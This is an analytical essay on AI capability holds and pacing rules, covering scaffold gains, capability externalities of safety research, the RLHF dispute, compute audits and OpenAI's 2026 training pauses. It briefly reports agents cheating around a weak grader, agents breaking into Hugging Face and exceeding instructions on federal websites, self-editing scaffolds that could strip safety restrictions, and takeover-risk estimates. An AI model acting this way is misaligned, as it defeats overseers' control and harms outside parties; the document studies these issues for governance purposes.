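*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that notes can't replace learning. It calls an agent with fixed weights a "frozen novice" because the agent begins every session as the same beginner, only with more notes. Better notes can improve its results, but they don't change how the model combines ideas. If this is right, notes would help copies repeat known kinds of work much more than they would help them form new concepts.

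Lasting learning would then require new weights, and a system may be able to change its weights without ordinary training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights studied its own mistakes and edited its weights directly. It became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had not seen. A checksum would detect such an edit, but a rule that banned only training runs might allow it.

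### Would most progress continue?

In one argument about data center moratoriums, capability comes from several layers. Pretraining, post-training and inference compute need large numbers of chips, which governments can restrict. Scaffolds, instructions and software designed for agents are text and ordinary code, and improving them takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. A moratorium would therefore restrict only half of the layers. A capability hold would restrict even less, because copies of the model would still have plenty of inference compute.

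The results so far give some idea of how far a fixed model can improve:

| Change around the same weights | Source | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewritten scaffold, SWE-bench | Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Self-rewritten scaffold, five benchmarks | Xu | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Self-rewritten scaffold, five benchmarks | Xu | GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 |
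| Skills written by people, SkillsBench | Li and colleagues | Average of 18 systems | 33.9 | 50.5 |
| Notes based on corrections | Tablan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | 39.7 |
| 12 hours of work instead of 2 | *EdgeBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |

Some of these gains are nearly as large as the difference between models. On SkillsBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro with skills solved 50.1 percent of tasks, almost as many as GPT-5.5 solved without skills in the same scaffold. *BODHI* (2026) reports a similar result on a narrow task, writing specifications for parts of an operating system. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 added 16.3 points, and giving Sonnet 4 a guide to the task added another 13.9.

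These gains seem to run out, though, while developers keep releasing new models. For the three models that improved, Xu's self-written scaffolds ended up scoring within about a point of scaffolds built by professional engineers, which suggests that both were close to the most a scaffold could add on those tasks. In *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.4 needed about six hours to reach the score that GPT-5.5, released roughly a month later, reached in two. A developer with a fixed model can triple its working time, but would need to triple it again to get a similar boost, and the curve of score against time is flattening.

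Some past progress in scaffolds also depended on better models. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of scientific ideas from 28 models, tool access helped the strongest quarter most and made the weakest quarter slightly worse. Goemans and colleagues likewise expect complex scaffolds to add more as the model improves. They accept the objection that the model remains an important limit, but worry mainly that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level hardly rises. A hold would stop the part of the trend that comes from better models.

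The claim that most progress would continue therefore looks too strong for a hold of several years. More plausibly, the system would improve a lot in the first months, then more slowly as copies accumulate tested skills and notes. Even people who make the half-the-stack argument allow that returns may flatten after a two- or threefold improvement. However, AI labor could bring the early gain very quickly. Zhang and colleagues ran only two rounds of their search at a time, but a developer with a hundred thousand copies could explore many more scaffolds in the same two weeks.

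### Why useful research labor raises capability

AI research labor depends on these improvements, so a developer can't simply refuse them. An agent that crashes on long outputs can't finish an experiment, and copies without shared notes keep repeating one another's mistakes. Better ways to keep records, recover from errors and review results would make the same copies more useful for alignment research, capabilities research and hacking. Zhou and colleagues used one system both to make a model resist jailbreaks and to make chips run faster.

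Some of what copies accumulate, such as notes on why one honesty test failed, would help few other projects, but a procedure for debugging training runs would help almost any AI research. General tools are harder to contain because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, knowledge of how to build a scaffold spreads freely once people have it. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold could also remove safety restrictions that the developers put there. Xu recommends keeping safeguards outside the code that the agent can edit.

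### Repeating the same tests on the same weights

The comparison that could separate the effects of tools and compute at OpenAI would also let an inspector measure capability creep. The inspector would save the weights, the original scaffold and a set of secret tasks when the hold begins, then repeat the tests at fixed intervals. These are invented results after six months:

| Scaffold | Notes and skills | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
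|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Original budget | 40 percent |
| Current | None | Original budget | 46 percent |
| Current | Current | Original budget | 53 percent |
| Current | Current | Ten times the budget | 60 percent |

If the original setup also solved 40 percent when the hold began, the scaffold has added 6 points, the notes and skills 7, and the extra tokens 7. If it solved a different share then, the tests or the serving software have changed. The split depends partly on the order of the changes, because a good scaffold may make notes more useful. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing at many budgets and reporting the whole curve, since a new scaffold may show its full value only at a large budget.

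The notes could contain answers to earlier tests, so the inspector also needs new tasks of similar difficulty. *EdgeBench* reduces a related problem by scoring an agent's work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result. New public techniques can also improve deployed models, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch benchmark leaderboards and retest their models when somebody finds such a technique.

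An inspector can easily miss small changes in a system's success rate. With 400 tasks and a success rate near 50 percent, the margin of error for the difference between two independent runs is about 7 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 5,000 tasks, or fewer if the inspector compares the results task by task. A rise of 1 point a month would be too small to detect from one month to the next but would add up to 12 points in a year, so the inspector should compare each result with the first one as well as the previous one.

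An average score can also hide new abilities, so the tasks should include some that the original system never solves. Tablan and colleagues tracked 84 such tasks for Mistral Large. Given notes based on corrections, the model solved 22 of them at least once with the same weights.

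## Alignment techniques that also raise capability

Scaffolds, notes and extra compute improve a system without changing its weights. Much alignment research aims to change the weights, which may also make the model better at other things. A gain in general capability that is a by-product of safety work is called a capability externality. If many thousands of copies of a model worked on alignment during a capability hold, they could produce such gains much faster than the field does now.

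### How safety work makes models more capable

The overlap between alignment and capability work depends partly on how "capability" is defined. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that safety work clearly adds to capability if the term includes how well an AI does what its user wants. But safety work can also raise capability in the narrower sense of what a model is able to do.

Reinforcement learning needs grades, so it works badly on tasks that are hard to grade. Scalable oversight methods could supply reliable grades for such tasks, and the same grades can train a model to do the tasks better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean process-based feedback, which grades the steps of a solution as well as the final answer. They also observe that this feedback improves performance in mathematics.

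Other work draws out abilities that a model already has. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, though some of that lead probably reflects new skills, and OpenAI wasn't doing safety work. Safety evaluators also have to draw out hidden abilities, because otherwise their tests could miss dangerous ones. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models with very large token budgets, it also showed others how to get higher scores from them.

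Training a model not to cheat makes more of its work usable. In Anthropic's April trial, agents found ways around the weak teacher, and the researchers had to disqualify those entries. If a fifth of an agent's results came from cheating, replacing them with honest work as good as the rest would yield 25 percent more usable results from the same chips, whether the project was about honesty or chip design.

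Interpretability findings can help researchers design better models. Anthropic's researchers found that transformers, the design behind most language models, contain small mechanisms called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In 2022, researchers at Stanford used that copying task to find out why an alternative to the transformer that needs less compute was worse at predicting text. They then designed a layer, H3, that could do the task, and closed most of the gap.

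### The dispute over human feedback

The longest argument about capability externalities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

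Here σ is the same logistic function that Epoch AI uses in its capability index, so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers with high scores, without anyone having to write down what makes an answer good.

Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017, hoping to move on to harder alignment methods. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Jan Leike took over the team when Christiano left in 2021. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in late 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Some alignment researchers concluded that RLHF, which was developed as a safety technique, had sped up the AI race they feared.

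Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that debate and other more ambitious proposals also involve learning from expensive human judgments, so researchers had to get the simple version working before they could study where it fails. He thought the effect on capabilities was small, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable models already were, making progress more abrupt when people found out.

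The main critic in the comments credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic put total investment at $200 to $500 billion, so the increase was 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had increased investment by that much, but not that RLHF deserved most of the credit. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

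They also disagreed about what RLHF had added. OpenAI trained its text-davinci-002 model to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was modestly better. But both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison leaves out part of what human feedback contributes, and their other training data may have differed. The critic pointed to Sydney, an aggressive chatbot that Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF, and called it economically unviable. Someone replied that the problem was poor training, because Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't.

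Some of Christiano's best arguments would not apply during a hold. Safety researchers would no longer be a small part of the field, since AI copies in the running example multiply alignment labor 174-fold while capabilities research is restricted. They also could not argue that someone else would soon have made the same advance, because the agreement is meant to prevent that. Christiano's warning about abrupt progress later would still apply.

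### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Ren and colleagues thought that verbal arguments of this kind were a poor guide to which safety work is distinct from capabilities work, so they measured the overlap:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. A model's value on this sum, which captured about 71 percent of the variation, is its capabilities score.
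3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 percent if the order is the same and −100 percent if it is reversed.

They count anything below 40 percent as low. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. In this selection of their results, a higher score on the benchmark always means a safer model:

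| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (scalable oversight) | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA (scalable oversight) | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
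| Calibration error | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in one study tracked capability closely. More capable models knew more about ethics, for example, but were also more sycophantic. Epoch AI tracks the price of capability with a subset of GPQA, a benchmark also designed for experiments on scalable oversight.

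The choice of formula can create a correlation between measured calibration and accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence, while another is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better.

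With only 26 models, these correlations are rough. A measured value of 30 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −10 to 60 percent. The models were also much weaker than today's. More importantly, a high correlation shows that capable models score well on a safety test, not that a technique for raising the safety score also raises capability. To find that out, a researcher has to apply the technique to one model and test that model before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model constant would last, because researchers have drifted away from such norms before. Holding weights or capability fixed would make it much harder to raise a safety score just by switching to a stronger model.

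Later evidence suggests that models may now behave better as they become more capable. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as also more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The larger Claude models also misbehaved less in Kaplan's audit. But newer models usually get better alignment training, so comparing generations can't show whether greater capability or better training improved their behavior.

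### Whether safety progress needs new models

A hold assumes that alignment research can continue without new frontier models. Anthropic has given the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for its existence, and critics reply that this is an excuse for building them. A 2026 forum study tested the claim on 521 safety papers and posts, mostly from 2019 to 2025. Its author took them from three annual reviews of the field and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge how much each central result depended on frontier models. It could score 477 of them:

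| Dependence on frontier models | Share |
|---|---|
| The result needed no experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| Weaker models were enough | 52.0% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 32.9% |
| Only frontier models could show the result | 2.7% |

Among the most-cited quarter of papers, the share that depended on frontier models rose to 7.3 percent. It was highest in control and monitoring, at 8.9 percent, probably because a weak model can't test a monitor realistically. No theory paper depended on frontier models, and 86.5 percent of interpretability papers fell in the first two groups.

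GPT-5.6 Sol's labels are not very reliable. The author checked only ten by hand and agreed with five, though the other five were off by just one level. The finding that few results strictly need a frontier model still seems fairly reliable, because the frontier-dependent share of a 100-result sample stayed between 0 and 5 percent under more and less demanding instructions. The study can't cover unpublished work inside AI companies, or research that nobody could do because the necessary model didn't exist.

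It also doesn't show whether safety results cluster around frontier releases. The author would expect this if safety depends on new models, but compares only years, not release dates. The share of work in the first two groups fell from 88 percent before 2023 to 61 percent in 2023, perhaps because capable chat models had given researchers something new to study. It then stayed about the same. What counts as "weaker" also changes over time, since a 2025 paper may have used a model that was behind the frontier that year but far ahead of the 2021 frontier.

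This is encouraging for a hold of a year or two, because most research would still be catching up with existing models. Over ten years, the backlog could run out, leaving researchers no new model behavior to study. The study also covers only the models researchers used, mostly as subjects or tools. A hold also depends on AIs working as researchers, a role in which better models have brought large gains.

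### Sorting techniques

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes experiments, conceptual research and direct work to make a particular AI system more aligned. Direct work changes the AI workforce immediately, while a research finding raises capability only when somebody applies it.

Some alignment training does not appear to raise capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding text about well-behaved AIs to a model's training data, and average performance on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that this work didn't test frontier models or realistic agent tasks.

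The evidence so far suggests this order, from the smallest likely externality to the largest, though much of it is judgment:

| Work | Likely gain in capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text about well-behaved AIs | None, perhaps a small loss | Benchmark scores fell slightly |
| Monitoring | Very small | It leaves the model unchanged |
| Evaluations | Small | They can show how to get more out of a model |
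| Training against jailbreaks | Small | More capable models were no better at resisting them |
| Interpretability | Usually small, occasionally large | A finding may lead to a better design |
| Training against cheating | Moderate | More of the model's work is usable |
| Conceptual research | Uncertain | A new idea about how models learn could help any developer |
| Scalable oversight | Large | Better grades can train models on hard tasks |
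| New general training methods | Large | They work on almost any task |

Whether a technique counts as capabilities work can depend on how it is used. A grader that only flags bad research for human review is a monitor, but it becomes a source of capability once a developer trains models on its grades. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities work in doubtful cases than count capabilities work as harmless.

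The most valuable work to do while capability is held fixed may also be the riskiest. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* finds that the weaknesses that make AIs bad at alignment research are similar to those that make them bad at AI research in general. Alignment research needs AIs that can reason well when no program can check the answer, but that ability would probably remove a bottleneck in capabilities research too.

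### Making AI researchers trustworthy

Copies that cheat or flatter their reviewers are poor alignment researchers, and the obvious remedy is more post-training. But as Kaplan notes, reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be honest and harmless. Anthropic also has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Repairing those environments helps an existing model only if its developer retrains it. A freeze on weights would forbid retraining, and under a capability limit, the retrained model might be too capable.

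More training can also make a model less trustworthy. *Selective Generalization* found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment in further training, and adding alignment examples to the training data was not enough to prevent the loss of alignment. It also cites Anthropic's report that training Claude 4 on safety research data made the model less aligned. A developer could therefore use up part of the permitted capability on an AI researcher that is better informed but less trustworthy.

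One answer is to allow a small, measured gain in capability. Anthropic's August 2026 trial rejected methods that made a model worse at general tasks, and a capability hold would also need to reject methods that made it too much better. By Ivanov's figures, the best open models gained 13.3 ECI points a year, so an allowance of 2 points would equal about eight weeks of progress. Ten techniques that each added one point would equal nine months, so the allowance should apply to the combined gain from all techniques. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, so an open-ended exception for post-training is dangerous.

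A developer could instead offset the gain by starting from a weaker base model. In Ivanov's data, a little under half of the yearly gain in scores came from better pretraining. If that applied to frontier models, using a base model from a year earlier would offset a gain of about 6 points from alignment training. The copies would know less, but that could be worth it if reviewers spend most of their time looking for cheating. Kaplan worries that smaller models with heavy reinforcement learning are less safe, which is a reason not to take this far.

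The remaining option is to develop a technique on small models and wait until the hold ends to use it on the AI workforce. This adds to the stock of unused methods that worries Larsen and colleagues, who warn that such methods can also leak or be stolen. They think the buildup does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained in the meantime. Holding back a technique also leaves the current AI copies as untrustworthy as before.

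A developer could combine these answers by using its small allowance for training that the copies need before anyone can rely on their work, and limiting general training methods to small models. The first full-scale use of those methods would still be risky, since results on small models may not hold for larger ones.

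## Rules for using AI research labor during a hold

An allowance for capability gains works only if someone can decide which projects count against it and check what a company's chips are doing. Between August and November 2026, several researchers drafted procedures for this, intended for pacing, where capabilities research shrinks but continues. A capability hold could use the same procedures with the permitted amount set at or near zero.

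The drafts are rough. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is very easy to support pacing the frontier and much harder to defend one of the flawed mechanisms for doing it. Larsen and Dean wrote the most detailed draft on auditing, but they are not very confident in any given detail of it.

### What counts as capabilities work

Westover and Sheffield define "capabilities activities," the uses of compute that a rule would restrict. Restricting them should slow AI progress a lot, even after companies adjust or relabel their projects to escape the rule. Experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

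Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, but Westover and Sheffield want to count less, both so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They exempt service to customers, "narrow safety activities," and "narrow product development." If the two narrow categories prove too hard to judge, they suggest dropping one or both of those exemptions, though a strict hold without the safety exemption would forbid the safety research it is meant to make time for.

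If it is unclear whether a project is safety or capabilities work, it counts as capabilities work. Some safety research is lost this way, but treating capabilities work as safety work would let the frontier advance. The rule suits pacing better than a strict hold, because a misclassified safety project can still use part of the permitted capabilities compute under pacing but has to stop under a strict hold.

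Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, an assumption that is less safe when AI labor is plentiful. Barnett's estimates suggest that eight chips are enough to develop many pretraining improvements, so a thousand AI copies could each work on an improvement with only 8,000 chips in total. Any exemption for small projects should therefore depend on their combined compute.

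### Logs, disclosures and audits

Larsen and Dean describe a routine that a company might repeat every two weeks:

1. The company logs every workload, including who started it, the chips and time it used, and the code, data or model involved. If an agent launched the job, the log links the job to the agent.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the workloads into capabilities work and everything else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much compute sat idle.
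3. The company publishes the totals, its likely errors, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The company classifies its own work before anyone else sees it. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes compute used for experiments to improve algorithms, for generating or filtering training data, and for inference that supports such work. If an AI copy designs a training experiment, the compute used to run the copy therefore counts along with the compute used for the experiment.

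In an example of a company before and after pacing, the share of compute for R&D outside capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4 to only 11 percent, because most of the freed compute goes to customers. The share for safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse, also rises from 4 to 11 percent.

The random sample makes it hard to hide a large project by splitting it up, because the chance of drawing some part of the project rises with the total compute it uses. If disguised capabilities work makes up 10 percent of the compute being sampled, 30 random draws have a 96 percent chance of including some of it. At 1 percent, the chance is 26 percent for each report but close to 100 percent over a year of reports. The auditor must still recognize the work from its description.

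A company could instead hide compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) has auditors check both that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that the company isn't using any others. Larsen and Dean worry most about compute outside the company and about misclassified projects, because a company under pressure can misreport both without anyone deciding to lie. Executives could also deceive the auditors, or a group of employees could deceive the executives. Larsen and Dean want legal penalties for false disclosures, so that chief executives have a reason to check what their companies report.

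Larsen and Dean argue that the basic routine is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies try hard to evade the rule. Their estimate comes from argument rather than a trial. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it would equal about 66,000 H100s for OpenAI's 2025 stock of chips. That is roughly a tenth of the compute that capabilities research uses before pacing in their example, and enough to run thousands of small experiments at a time.

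They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect the delay alone to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun some of the reporting. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three published measures, and the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor the measures from inside the company.

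### Compute for customers and published research

The AI Futures Project's August proposals rely less on classification. Their 70 percent minimum for outside customers and 25 percent minimum for published safety research would leave at most 5 percent for anything else, including capabilities research.

A company could get around the customer minimum by having an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buying that data. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The group proposes that companies agree to do neither. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check that they comply, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

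For the 25 percent, auditors would mainly check that the company publishes its results and code. They would not have to decide whether each project is really about safety, which the company knows far more about than they do. This is possible because publication reduces what a company can gain from capabilities research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better training method costs $10 million to find and earns its owner $50 million if rivals don't have it. A company that keeps the method secret makes a profit of $40 million. If it has to publish, its rivals use the method too, and the company loses most of the $50 million but still pays the $10 million.

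This removes much of the reward for disguising capabilities work as safety work, but it doesn't give the company a strong reason to do good safety work. The company has to spend the 25 percent on published research anyway, so if it runs a capabilities project there, it gives up only the safety research it could have done instead. A company with more chips than its rivals might also gain more than they do from a shared method.

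Publication has several costs:

- Companies would avoid using their production code and best algorithms in safety experiments, because these would leak. The results might then say less about the models that matter.
- Red teams would have to publish working attacks unless auditors let them withhold the details.
- Any capabilities findings would reach every developer, including those outside the hold.
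- Copies could produce far more research than outsiders could read closely.

The AI Futures Project proposes exceptions to limit the first two drawbacks. A company could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, by prior agreement, and its researchers could ask auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see everything and make sure that the company still published any capabilities progress. The group alternatively suggests letting companies keep safety research private while auditors estimate how much its findings would help their frontier models. This would protect secrets, but it would require the difficult judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

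The group would require companies to publish all of their AI research, but only under an international agreement. If the United States imposed this requirement alone, Chinese developers could use the published research without accepting any limit, though they may steal much of it anyway.

Compute for safety research also has to be taken from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether it should come from customers or from capabilities research. In the baseline simulation, taking it from customers, with more of it early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. When the starting chance was 25 percent, it fell to 14 percent. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody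 has measured. Gan also finds that a company loses little by fixing the compute shares before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities, as much of it probably does to some extent.

### Older models and a risk ceiling

In place of the compute minimums, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use an AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would read records of what newer models did and decide whether any of it counted as AI research.

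Under this rule, the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, so outsiders would have time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which AIs doing the research could sabotage it or align the next model to themselves. The group projects that it would slow progress less than the compute minimums at low capability levels and more at high ones.

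A company could evade the rule by running its newest model on hidden chips. Lifland points out that it could also do the research outside the company with a publicly released model and bring the results back in, or use another company's new model. Auditors would therefore need the same complete account of compute as under a compute cap.

During a hold, the nine-month rule only delays the use of a company's best model, because the model ages without a better one replacing it. If the company finishes that model on the day the hold begins, researchers can't use it for nine months, and then the rule stops restricting it. A six-month hold would end before they could use it. Relying on an older model in the meantime could make research much less efficient. On the trend Jaffe and Sherburn measured, where the efficiency of the best models' experiments doubles every three months, a model nine months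 behind would get about an eighth as much from each chip. It could also leave more of the work to people, which would slow research further.

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. It could also allow AI safety research only within the published 25 percent, so that auditors would not have to distinguish it from capabilities work outside that share.

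The group would most like to see a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance per company per month of an irreversible AI takeover, as estimated by outside assessors. The group admits that this risk is enormously high. If three companies stayed at the ceiling for a year and a half, the chance of a takeover would be about 42 percent. A ceiling would at least reward a company for choosing safer designs or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But the group concedes that it might not reward long-term safety research, the main use of AI labor in a hold, and that companies would press assessors for low estimates.

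### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI has already paused some of its training voluntarily. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

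Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause was only partial, as the title of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) indicates. Axios reported that it covered some reinforcement learning and was to last two weeks.

The company described its safety work as securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' chains of thought, and advancing alignment research. Securing and monitoring existing agents is necessary before anyone runs huge numbers of them, but a hold is mainly meant to make time for alignment research.

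A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, the agents had copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later linked the pause, which ended on October 1, to a research model that had gained limited internet access.

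The September pause covered evaluation of the most capable models as well as training. Evaluations and red teaming are among the alignment tasks that copies can do best, so a pause called because of poor containment can also stop some of the most useful safety work. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

OpenAI had paused some training, but its researchers kept using AI for research, including research that could make later models more capable. Work by agents continued to grow, and their running time per human workday nearly doubled between mid-August and October.

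There is less evidence on where the compute went. The Korean article *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026) notes that OpenAI's September 6 report charts how its GPU allocation changed when it applied safety measures, which AI companies rarely disclose. OpenAI published the report before the second pause, so the charts can't cover that pause. GPU allocation also doesn't show how much alignment research resulted.

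OpenAI told the Associated Press, Condon's news agency, that it expects to pause again as other problems emerge. Condon also quotes President Donald Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes." For now, American companies will probably have to make such decisions themselves.

### Eight projects under three rules

To see where the rules differ, suppose the running example's 173,000 AI workdays per day are split among eight projects in the invented shares below. Under the capabilities definition, the allowance is zero. The nine-month rule includes the exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research. Each entry is a judgment about how inspectors would probably apply the rule.

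| Project | Share of AI labor | Capabilities definition | Published safety research | Nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster serving kernel | 5% | Forbidden | Allowed, but rivals get it too | Older models only |
| Shared memory for research agents | 10% | Forbidden | Allowed, but rivals get it too | Older models only |
| Grader for training models on hard-to-check work | 10% | Forbidden | Allowed, but rivals get it too | Older models only |
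| Honesty fine-tune of the frontier model | 15% | Doubtful, so forbidden | Allowed, but training code may leak | Doubtful |
| Interpretability tool | 20% | Allowed | Allowed, with architecture details withheld | Any model |
| Red teaming of the frontier model | 20% | Allowed | Allowed, with working attacks withheld | Any model |
| Monitor for agents' reasoning | 10% | Allowed | Allowed, but attackers can study it | Any model |
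| Theory of how training shapes a model's goals | 10% | Allowed | Allowed at little cost | Any model |

The capabilities definition forbids 40 percent of the labor, or about 69,000 workdays a day. If inspectors accept the honesty fine-tune as narrow safety work, the forbidden share falls to 25 percent, or 43,000. If they instead apply Larsen and Dean's wording strictly, they might also forbid the interpretability tool and the theory, because either could help someone design a better model. The forbidden share would then be 70 percent, or 121,000 workdays.

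The publication rule does not exclude any of the eight by subject, but it limits the total compute for safety research and deters companies from projects whose results they want to keep private. The nine-month rule allows all eight, but at least a quarter of the labor would be off limits to newer models. Without the safety exemptions, all of it would be. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause, in which companies may use their compute only for outside customers, would forbid all eight.

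A limit on pretraining loss would allow all eight because, as Kaplan notes, that loss doesn't depend on what developers do after pretraining. Repeated tests of the whole system could detect a gain from the shared memory, however the project was labeled.

The rules differ most in how they treat the serving kernel. Work on it takes only 5 percent of the labor, but if the kernel let the same chips run 50 percent more copies, it would add about 86,000 workdays a day. That is more than the capabilities definition forbids in the table. The kernel would also make reinforcement learning cheaper once the hold ended. A company might get it approved as narrow product development for customers, then use it to run its research copies.

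Losing 40 percent of the labor would by itself slow research only a little. With a duplication exponent of 0.5 and 10 percent of the work done at the human pace, progress would fall from 5.9 to 5.3 times the human rate. The loss would be far greater if people needed the honesty fine-tune before they could trust any of the copies' results, because adding copies to the permitted projects could not replace the fine-tune.

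Reserving a small amount of compute for such projects would avoid this. In Larsen and Dean's example, non-capabilities R&D uses 11 percent of a company's compute after pacing. If all eight projects together used that much, the four that the definition forbids would need about 4.4 percent. But Larsen and Dean expect a 6 percent error even from strong audits, which is larger than this allowance, so auditors might be unable to tell whether a company had kept to the allowance or doubled it.
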